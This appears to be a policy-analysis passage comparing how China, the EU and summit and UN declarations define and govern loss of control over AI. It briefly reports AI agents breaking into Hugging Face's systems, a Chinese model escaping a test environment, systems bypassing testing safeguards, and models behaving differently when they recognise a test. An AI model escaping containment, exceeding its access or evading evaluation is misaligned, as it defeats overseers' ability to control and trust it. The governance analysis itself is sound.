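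Helberg is the architect of Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains. In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed its San Francisco Declaration, which proposes closer coordination on sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure and supply chain security. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls this bloc politics that turns supply chains into "instruments of strategic competition". It also quotes a Spanish institute's observation in January that the original initiative was "still without an implementation mechanism". So far, the pact may have increased Chinese suspicion more than it has restricted Chinese supplies.

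In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. The proposal came three months after Xi's complaint about national security. It weakens the Chinese claim that such restrictions are merely a cover for hegemony, since Beijing evidently thinks a government can restrict exports for both safety and advantage.

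Scholars of international relations call this pattern a security dilemma. One state takes a step it regards as defensive, another sees it as aggression and responds in kind, and both become less secure. A critic quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* complains that Amodei ignores the concept and makes the danger he fears more likely by emphasising hostility towards China.

### Mixed motives and shared costs

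People with something to gain from a warning are sometimes right. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons, backed international limits on them. Some Europeans suspected that American companies had substitutes ready and wanted to capture the market. DuPont did have a commercial interest, but that didn't change the fact that chlorofluorocarbons destroyed ozone. Similarly, even if a slowdown would suit Anthropic's shareholders, OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face's systems.

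Motives still matter in writing the rules, because a company or government that is right about a danger may propose a remedy that also excludes its rivals. This is a good reason to have other people draft the remedy, which is roughly Karpf's point, but it doesn't justify doing nothing.

Some measures also have little effect on who is ahead. If each government promised to warn the other about an escaped agent, both would suffer some embarrassment, but neither would become much less competitive. A promise not to deploy a model that resists shutdown would affect them slightly less equally, because the leader will probably build such a model first and so be restricted first. China could therefore accept that promise without fearing that it would be kept in second place.

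For larger limits, the Institute for Law & AI argues that a close contest strengthens the case for a truce, because cooperation preserves the balance of power while a race might upset it. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. But an American official might conclude from Rhodium Group's figures for computing power that the contest is not close, and that a truce would waste an advantage.

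In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein accept that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently second. They want Washington to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Their premise is persuasive, but the threat could easily backfire. It might well be lawful, given how the International Court of Justice treated the American embargo on Nicaragua, but it is the kind of pressure that Beijing condemns as "unilateral coercive measures".

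*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) instead proposes keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the safety talks, so that the hardest dispute does not block the rest. But this would not satisfy Chinese sceptics. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted before the September 2026 summit that the talks would produce "toothless risk management clauses" and no concessions on the issues China truly cares about.

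### Conduct that would reveal motives

A government or company reveals most about its motives when it accepts a disadvantage that a purely competitive one would refuse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals to do the same. This is some evidence of sincerity, since outsiders with access like an employee's could find things that embarrass the company. But it does not threaten the company's lead. Accepting a ceiling on AI development that allowed Chinese laboratories to catch up would be much stronger evidence.

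A government could also commit to the same rule whoever is ahead. The rule would have to depend on a property of the model, such as whether its developers can reliably shut it down, rather than on the developer's nationality or the date. American officials could say now that they would accept the rule if China took the lead. That is easy to say, but it would give Beijing a statement to quote back to them later.

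Another test is whether a government keeps safety separate from trade, as Sheehan wants Washington to do. If the chip controls stayed in place and Chinese officials still shared what they knew about agents that resist shutdown, it would be harder to claim that they only wanted chips. If they withheld the information until Washington relaxed the controls, Western sceptics would have a better case. Washington could pass the same test by sharing a safety technique and asking for nothing in return.

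Governments can also start with their own companies. Concordia, a group that follows Chinese AI safety, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results with any release in the past year. A syndicated column in the Jewish World Review cites this finding and urges Beijing to demand more of its industry, and Silicon Valley to tone down warnings it does not intend to act on. Beijing could require tests for resistance to shutdown as well as for political content, and publish the results, without letting in foreign inspectors. In Washington, House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that AI companies can regulate themselves. As long as that is the policy, American warnings to China about runaway AI will be less convincing.

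A government's refusal to accept a burdensome limit on AI does not by itself show that its talk of safety was a pretext. It may sincerely fear loss of control but still reject the limit because it expects the other side to cheat.

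## Do the two sides mean the same danger?

Even two sincere governments could misunderstand each other if they used the same phrase for different dangers. Officials in China and the EU have each described in writing what losing control of AI would look like, and the passages are short enough to compare almost word for word. What they ask of companies is also evidence of what they mean, and perhaps better evidence, because testing and supervision cost money.

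### Three passages compared

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) contains China's first detailed description of the danger. TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. It released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025 with the national computer emergency response centre. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), reproduces the new version's passage on the danger. The EU's definition is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice.

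| Element | China, version 1.0 (2024) | China, version 2.0 (2025) | EU Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying itself | "conducting self-replication" | "replicate itself" | "self-replication" |
| Gaining resources | "autonomously acquiring external resources" | "autonomously acquire external resources" | No separate item, but "power-seeking behaviour" usually includes it |
| Seeking power | "seeking for external power" | "seek external power" | "power-seeking behaviour" |
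| Self-awareness | "become self-aware" | "develop self-awareness" | Absent; the nearest item is "self-reasoning" |
| A jump in ability | Absent | "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" | "self-improvement", which need not be sudden |
| Hiding and resisting | Absent | Absent | "deception, resistance to goal modification" |
| Outcome | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | AI "competing with humanity for control" | People "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |

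All three passages cover self-replication, the pursuit of power and, on the usual reading of "power-seeking", the gathering of resources. This substantial overlap is in the part of the danger that engineers can observe. If an agent copies itself to another server, for example, Chinese and European testers can both see the copy.

The outcomes they describe differ more. Both Chinese passages describe an AI system that wants control and tries to take it, while the European definition describes people losing the ability to control AI. Suppose a company's AI agents kept trading on a stock exchange because nobody had built a working way to stop them. This would fit the European definition even if the agents sought nothing beyond their next trade, but it would not fit the Chinese passages well.

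The other large difference is that the Chinese wording refers to self-awareness, while the EU's Code refers to "self-reasoning". The EU's term is more modest. It means that a model can reason about itself, for example by recognising that someone is testing it, and engineers can measure that. Few safety researchers think a system must be conscious to escape control, and the agent that learned to run to the wrong spot for its coin was not conscious. An official who took the Chinese wording literally might think the danger will not arise until a machine becomes conscious. The drafters may not have meant it so literally, since the Chinese heading of the 2025 passage puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, which the English version drops.

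In 2024 TC260 put the passage last in a list of "ethical risks" that arise when people apply AI, after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. Its separate list of risks inherent in AI included foreign export restrictions on chips and software, but not an AI system seizing control. It therefore seems unlikely that the drafters were then thinking of loss of control as an engineering fault.

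In version 2.0, the drafters moved the passage to a new category of "derivative" risks, which also covers lost jobs and pressure on electricity and water supplies, according to Jiang (2025) in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. They also made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) highlight two practical measures that accompany this principle: people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and systems should have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These measures are close to the European concern with being able to shut a model down, closer than the passage about self-awareness would suggest.

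Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer still take version 2.0 seriously as evidence of Chinese thinking, because its main audience appears to be domestic. The regulator released it during China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week.

### Words with several meanings

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*). Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua CISS glossary, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing, so he proposed one. By his definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not follow the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee and intervene in its operation.

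The "or" makes this definition very broad. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent would count, because it fails to do what people intended, even though anyone can switch it off. The second half, on oversight and intervention, is much narrower and close to the European definition. Negotiators who want a bilingual definition could start from that half alone.

Chinese drafters also use 失控 for different things. In version 2.0 it describes terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which is misuse. In the official English text of version 1.0, "loss of control" appears in a list of ordinary failures in areas such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The heading of the 2025 passage on runaway AI uses 脱离人类控制, "breaking away from human control", and the passage does not contain 失控. Counting uses of 失控 in Chinese policy texts could therefore both overestimate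 and underestimate official concern.

Li suggests borrowing from the international law on when a state controls an armed group. Under the looser test, "overall control", the state must organise, coordinate or plan the group's operations as well as pay for or equip it. The stricter test, "effective control", requires direct orders for the particular acts. These tests do not fit AI well. AI agents are useful because they act without an order for each step, so many would count as uncontrolled under the stricter test while working normally. A company could meet the looser test by equipping an agent and planning its operations, even if it could not stop the agent. The tests may be more useful for deciding who is responsible after an accident.

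Western usage is not settled either. According to *Global Policy* by Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, policymakers still had no uniform definition of loss of control in November 2025. Apollo Research proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Such grades might help with 失控, because Chinese writers already use it for everything from a misbehaving program to a threat to human survival.

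Controllability (可控) is at least as ambiguous, and official texts use it in different senses side by side. Tsinghua CISS quotes measures from version 2.0 that include filters to ensure the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". The guidelines on AI agents that Chinese regulators issued in May 2026 make controllability a principle for the whole life of an agent. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), a translation with commentary, says the guidelines also strongly emphasize "indigenous controllability", meaning less dependence on foreign chips and software.

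The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English speakers usually, but not consistently, use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. Translators from Chinese have to choose one word or give both. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "Safety/Security" in its translation. CAICT is a research academy under China's industry ministry. An 安全 test could check whether a model resists shutdown, whether hackers can steal it or whether it criticises the Communist Party. A count of Chinese "AI safety" standards is therefore little guide to work on loss of control unless someone checks what the standards test.

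The distinction between "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险, also translated as "intrinsic and derivative") has a similar problem. Version 2.0 classes runaway AI as a derivative risk, but the 2026 guidelines put "loss of operational control" under the intrinsic security of agents. Xi Jinping's request that governments take both kinds of risk seriously therefore covers loss of control under either scheme, but it does not show what he thinks causes it.

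### Two readings of Xi's wording

In the DigiChina forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati and Xiaomeng Lu draw different conclusions from his choice of words. Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thinks that by 失控 ("loss of control") he probably meant AI systems misbehaving. But she doubts that he shares safety researchers' worry about misalignment, or that China's other policy signals reflect it. She treats the phrase "inherent risks" as no more than a possible hint that Xi was thinking of flaws in how models are designed.

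Arcesati also points to an essay that the party's leading theory journal published the day before the speech. Taken at face value, the essay suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. This is fairly close to a concern about passive loss of control. The Chinese party is evidently willing to discuss that subject at home, even if sovereignty-first governments may dislike discussing it with foreigners.

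Lu sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". While Chinese models were well behind, officials regarded model safety as a distant concern and relied on regulating applications. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Lu argues, China needs to engage with shared concerns if it wants to lead. Xi had also spoken about AI safety in more detail than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic, and notes that China still makes only modest demands of foundation model developers.

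The two readings are compatible. Arcesati mainly asks which danger Xi meant, and Lu asks how much importance he gives it. Beijing could be taking AI safety more seriously while thinking mostly of erratic agents and social disorder.

Other evidence supports Arcesati's caution. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely to happen soon. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts find American scenarios overstated because the scenarios assume agents with "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". These experts argue that people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and access, or shut it down.

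Events have since weakened that argument. Like the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face, a Chinese model got out of a test environment in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Limits on access depend on the people and software that enforce them, and engineers in both countries have now seen such limits fail.

On the other side, two Chinese scholars read version 2.0 much as Lu reads the speech. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought existential risks, including AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour, "into policy considerations". Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the framework's focus on human control a "major leap". Wang's commentary appeared on the regulator's website, so officials were at least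 content for people to read the framework this way.

### Evidence from a larger set of documents

A few prominent passages could mislead, so it helps to look at many documents. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) read 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments, companies and legal scholars, all in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. They extracted 430 quotations, sorted them by type of risk and type of policy, and rated the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. Two of them rated each overlap independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

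They found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable AI systems and a lack of transparency for users. Privacy was the only major risk with weak overlap. Loss of control came under "dangerous capabilities", together with weapons, hacking and mass persuasion, and this category received a moderate rating.

Despite the moderate rating, there is a large imbalance. Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about models that act autonomously, copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more discussion of such models in American documents. Chinese drafters also tended to treat dangerous knowledge as a kind of forbidden content. One Chinese benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography. TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft standard but removed the reference from a later draft.

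The study is already dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, five months before TC260 published its first framework. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that his successor has rescinded. The study also compares China with the United States, not with the EU. It is most useful as a record of how little Chinese documents contained about loss of control in early 2024, which makes the later change in official language more striking.

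### Rules for agents and tests before release

China's May 2026 guidelines are its most specific attempt so far to keep AI agents under control. Regulators and companies are to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. The user keeps the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide where agents may operate and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For uses such as entertainment and office work, companies mostly assess themselves.

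The guidelines mainly address everyday failures, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed "behavioural loss of control" (行为失控) alongside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. But the guidelines also call for tools to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, which would also be useful against a much more capable agent. The Straits Times describes this call as a requirement for developers, but in Geopolitechs' translation it reads more like a research priority.

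The larger weakness is that the guidelines set the level of supervision by where people use an agent and its possible effects there, while the EU's Code applies to the most advanced models whatever their use. An office assistant could run on China's most capable model and still face only light supervision. Loss of control might also begin inside a laboratory, before a model has any users. TC260 could narrow this gap, since version 2.0 grades risk by a system's level of intelligence as well as by the type and scale of its use. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, the committee began recruiting organisations to draft a formal grading standard, according to Sheehan and Singer.

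The government also wants agents to spread quickly. A policy from August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 for agents and other new smart devices and applications. The government is trying to work out how to supervise agents while putting them into most of the economy.

The difference from Europe is sharper on tests before release. Companies that sign the EU's Code must assess loss of control before they put a model on the market. Chinese law already requires security assessments for many public AI services, but the binding rules have mainly concerned political content. The guidance in version 2.0 goes further. In the English text, developers "will be required" to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The Chinese sentence has no word for "required" and only states that developers test regularly. Since the framework isn't binding, the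 Chinese wording is the better guide to what companies must do.

Newer projects could turn this guidance into practice, though so far they concentrate on other problems. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that addresses concerns such as data leaks and invented facts. Companies can choose whether to register for CAICT's 2026 assessments. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a standard on emergency response mentions frontier risks only briefly. However, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a 90-page report in which a major standards body identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, expects more testing of models' capabilities before release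 and stricter rules on what companies may release.

### Institutions, companies and research

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. Its Chinese name instead puts development before safety and calls the body a research network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, describe it as a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Its main job is to represent China abroad, and in June 2025 they saw few signs that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do.

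Some of the association's members do run tests, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The tests check for problems ranging from damage to China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of the tests. They think many of the association's experts are genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government supports the association mostly to have a voice in international discussions. If so, talking to the association is a good way to reach concerned scientists, but it would reveal little about what the government will require of companies.

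Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments on testing and transparency in December 2024. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a voluntary framework for managing frontier AI risks, including loss of control.

Little public evidence shows what companies do with such frameworks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and nine of those results were available by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

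These figures probably make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. The count goes back to 2021, when few people published such tests, and the companies may have tested models privately. A company can also release many small variants of one model, few of which would need a separate test for loss of control. Still, nine results out of 857 by launch is very few, and some of those nine may concern political content or invented facts rather than loss of control.

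Chinese researchers have been more open. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). An earlier edition of Concordia's report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), reported an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over six months and identified 11 key research groups. Some of that work tested language models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", terms that also appear in TC260's passage.

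Concordia counts technical papers it classes as frontier safety research. The count measures activity, not quality, and depends on what qualifies. The comparison over time is also rough, because the 2024 figure is a six-month average and the later ones are for single months. AI research as a whole has grown too, so safety may not have gained a larger share of it. Still, a nearly fourfold increase is unlikely to be noise, and it suggests that a good number of Chinese scientists mean the same danger as their Western colleagues. Most of the groups are at universities, however, and companies decide when to release a model.

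### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be published Chinese test results for loss of control. The results would need to cover a named frontier model, appear by its release, and show whether it copied itself, evaded oversight or resisted correction and shutdown. If the testers also explained their methods, foreign researchers could see whether both sides were testing for the same behaviour. European regulators would have to publish something comparable, since companies send their full reports under the Code to the AI Office. Good results would not prove a model safe, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

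New regulation could also show whether the passage on runaway AI was meant seriously. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards to implement it, and rules on labelling AI-generated content soon took effect. If TC260 now makes regular testing for loss of control compulsory, that would be strong evidence of serious concern. It would be even stronger evidence if the regulator delayed a popular Chinese model and said it did so because the developers could not reliably stop the model. New compulsory tests that cover only content and data leaks would support Arcesati's doubts.

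Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new Chinese standards group, has suggested exploring international recognition of evaluation results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. As a simpler first step, Chinese and European testers could review the same 50 records of agents misbehaving and separately mark which ones they would call loss of control. They would probably agree about an agent that copied itself to avoid shutdown. Their answers about a chatbot that broke a censorship rule, or an agent that ignored a user's privacy, would show where their ideas of control differ.

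## What summit and United Nations texts have in common

Unlike a national policy, a joint declaration needs wording that every signatory will accept. China and the EU have both signed three of the main AI summit declarations since 2023. Of these, only the Bletchley Park declaration refers to AI escaping human control, and it does so loosely. Governments have written more precise texts about the danger, but China has signed none of them.

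### Seven texts, 2023 to 2026

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten national leaders and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

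The summits then grew. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). A year later in New Delhi, 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026).

Smaller groups wrote the two most recent texts. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). On 9 November, President Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call, which the Élysée first published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the same text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories.

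| Text | Signed by China, EU, US, India? | Loss of control | Rights | Sovereignty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | All four | Loosely: "unintended issues of control" | Human rights and fundamental freedoms | Approaches may differ with "national circumstances" | Cooperate "as appropriate", support research |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | EU, US | Absent | "Democratic values, the rule of law and human rights" | No clause | Create or expand AI safety institutes |
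| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | EU, US, India | In detail: evading oversight, deception, self-replication | International human rights law | "Different domestic capacities" | Plan to identify risk thresholds and share testing practices |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | China, EU, India | Absent | AI should be "human rights based" | Countries need "ownership of their transition strategies" | Platform for public-interest AI, studies of energy and jobs |
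| New Delhi, February 2026 | All four | Absent | Absent | "Respecting national sovereignty" | Voluntary platforms and guidelines |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | EU (Commission president) | AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" | International law, without naming rights | No clause | Mandatory testing before deployment, shared incident reports, a possible international institution |
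| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Named as "loss of control" | Human rights absent, whistleblowers protected | Oversight by "competent national authorities" | Shutdown mechanisms, published test results, incident alerts |

None of these texts is a treaty. Before the Paris summit, EU member states approved the 2025 statement by written procedure as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"), according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

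The rights column shows that neither of the two texts of late 2026 mentions human rights, even though mostly rights-first governments signed them. China signed the Bletchley and Paris statements, which do mention human rights, so general language about rights has evidently not stopped it from signing a non-binding text. Europeans have also signed a text about control that lacks such language, which supports the idea that many rights-first governments hold the modest position, on which a safety agreement need only avoid excusing violations. But they may have taken rights for granted among friends, and could insist on including them if China were part of the negotiations.

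China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is harder to interpret. China probably did not object to the description of the danger, since four months later TC260 published its own passage about AI that replicates itself and seeks power. It probably did not object to the reference to human rights law either, given what it signed before and afterwards. The ministers also spoke of promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models and planned to cooperate through AI safety institutes. China had no such institute at the time and may have disliked the idea of external evaluation. This is a guess, and an ordinary diplomatic quarrel could also explain the missing signature.

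### How one sentence suits both sides

A sentence in the Bletchley Declaration shows how drafters get rival governments to sign. The governments agreed on "building respective risk-based policies across our countries to ensure safety". They would do this while "collaborating as appropriate" and recognising that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Almost every qualification in it helps somebody:

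- "Respective" means that each government writes its own policy. A sovereignty-first state can sign because nobody else will write one for it.
- "Risk-based" is familiar to Europeans, whose AI Act sets stricter rules for riskier systems. It is also acceptable in Beijing, where regulators grade AI by risk too.
- "As appropriate" lets each government decide when to cooperate, and on what.
- "National circumstances" is very close to the "national conditions" that China's ambassador had invoked at the Security Council that July.
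- "Applicable legal frameworks" reassures the other side. For a European government these include human rights treaties, so it has not conceded that national circumstances excuse everything.

If the drafters had deleted "respective" and "as appropriate", the governments would have promised to build safety policies together. China could then have asked whether foreigners would have a say in its licensing rules, and the American government might well have asked the same. If the drafters had instead deleted "applicable legal frameworks", the sentence would have come close to the Chinese position, and Europeans would have had reason to object.

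The drawback is that no government could be shown to have broken this promise. A country would comply whether it had strict tests for frontier models or had decided, in view of its national circumstances, to have no tests.

Verbs can also weaken a text. In the New Delhi declaration, governments "take note of" six initiatives. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that this phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval, and diplomats elsewhere tend to use it the same way. The declaration also uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk".

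A loosely worded declaration can still lead to useful work. At Bletchley the governments also resolved to support international research on frontier AI safety. The scientific review that followed defines loss of control much better than the declaration did, and its advisers included a Chinese nominee. A more demanding declaration without China might not have led to such a review.

### At the United Nations

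The General Assembly has adopted its main AI resolutions by consensus, so each bloc has had to accept language from the other. In March 2024 it adopted an American-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which emphasises human rights throughout the life of an AI system. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution. But the two texts are not much evidence of agreement on loss of control, because the American one lists accidents and malicious actors among the dangers without mentioning systems that escape control, and the Chinese one is about access and skills.

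In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance through resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members are to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. Neither covers military AI, which WAICO and the Council of Europe convention also leave out.

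The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN members together with those other groups. The Dialogue produced a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated declaration, so no government had to agree to a common description of any danger.

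In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This helps explain why texts that nearly every country signs contain so little about loss of control.

The scientific panel was more direct about the danger than the governments. It reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. This makes the panel easier for sovereignty-first states to accept, but it also lets governments welcome the findings without acting on them. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but Tanner and colleagues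 note that it currently has no mandate for later sessions.

The Security Council came closer to the subject on 23 September 2026, at a meeting that France convened. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* ("Security Council discusses AI development and responses to security risks"; Shang and Tan, 2026) summarises several governments' statements. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted AI capabilities to grow no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control them, and urged states to write common rules within the UN. Russia's deputy ambassador said that the first step in reducing the risks was to ensure human control over what AI does. But he wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus.

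That is a plainer statement about human control than Russian officials made when they welcomed WAICO. It also shows that Russia and France both want people to control AI, but that only France wants common rules on how to do it. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress at the frontier of AI was no reason to pause.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, again linked safety to access. Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) ("China calls for AI that does good and benefits humanity") reports his view that countries have a right to choose their own AI technology, and that exclusive "small circles" create safety hazards by splitting technical standards. He asked for better regulation, emergency response and "cross-border cooperation mechanisms" (跨国协作机制) to address AI's inherent and secondary risks. A system for warning other countries about an escaped agent would be one such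 mechanism, so this request may be an opening for cooperation on loss of control. He mentioned humans keeping the final decision only when discussing military AI.

Company heads and scientists were more specific. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He addressed loss of control separately, through common testing standards and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. So although Amodei considers loss of control a major danger, he did not offer it as the easiest subject for a universal promise. Misuse by terrorists is an easier subject because no government has to admit that its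 own companies might fail.

### Did the danger fade from the texts and return?

Governments raised concerns about loss of control at Bletchley and described them more precisely at Seoul. The subject then disappeared from the texts until 2026. The Seoul ministers recognised that models might evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or copy and adapt themselves without human permission. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous models. This description is far more specific than Bletchley's "issues of control", and a safety researcher could work from it.

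The Seoul ministers planned to define thresholds at which AI risks would become severe, and aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. According to TVC News, a Nigerian broadcaster, governments and companies expected the Paris summit to define red lines for AI, but it "went the other way". In the final statement, the signatories merely noted the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, refused to sign, partly because the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". The United States did not sign either, but China did.

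Accounts of the Paris summit suggest that the omission was deliberate. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from a British defence think tank, describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations moved presentations on company safety frameworks to hotels around the city, and the new edition of the scientific review ended up in a back room. Discussion of existing harms was muted too, so removing talk of extinction made little room for them. eTrade for all published a commentary that treats the Paris statement as ending the "Bletchley AI safety narrative" and strengthening AI sovereignty.

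There is little sign that China caused this. France wanted investment, and Macron announced €109 billion of it around the summit. India then made development the theme in New Delhi and "widened the lens", according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). In Seoul, India had accepted the detailed passage on evading oversight, so it presumably did not oppose the idea itself. When the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met without China in June 2026, their AI discussions centred on child safety, supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents, according to Tanner and colleagues.

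The danger of losing control of AI returned to joint texts in September 2026, about 28 months after Seoul. Signatories of the Call for Control pointed to capable AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Hugging Face had been attacked in July, and the company's head, Clément Delangue, described the attack to the Security Council two days after the Call appeared. Evidence of actual failures is the most likely reason the danger returned to joint texts, but so far it has done so only in texts with far fewer signatories than the Paris and New Delhi declarations.

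### Common ground or convenient vagueness?

An optimist can read these texts as proof that governments agree on the danger of losing control of AI. China, the EU, the United States and India all accepted it in 2023, even though relations between Washington and Beijing were strained. A sceptic can answer that the agreement survives only where the wording is vague and the text requires no action. If so, we should expect fewer governments to support a text as it becomes more precise or more demanding.

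At first, the table seems to support the sceptic's view. China signed only one of the texts about the danger, the vaguest. It did not sign the detailed Seoul passage, the September call for mandatory testing or the Paris Call.

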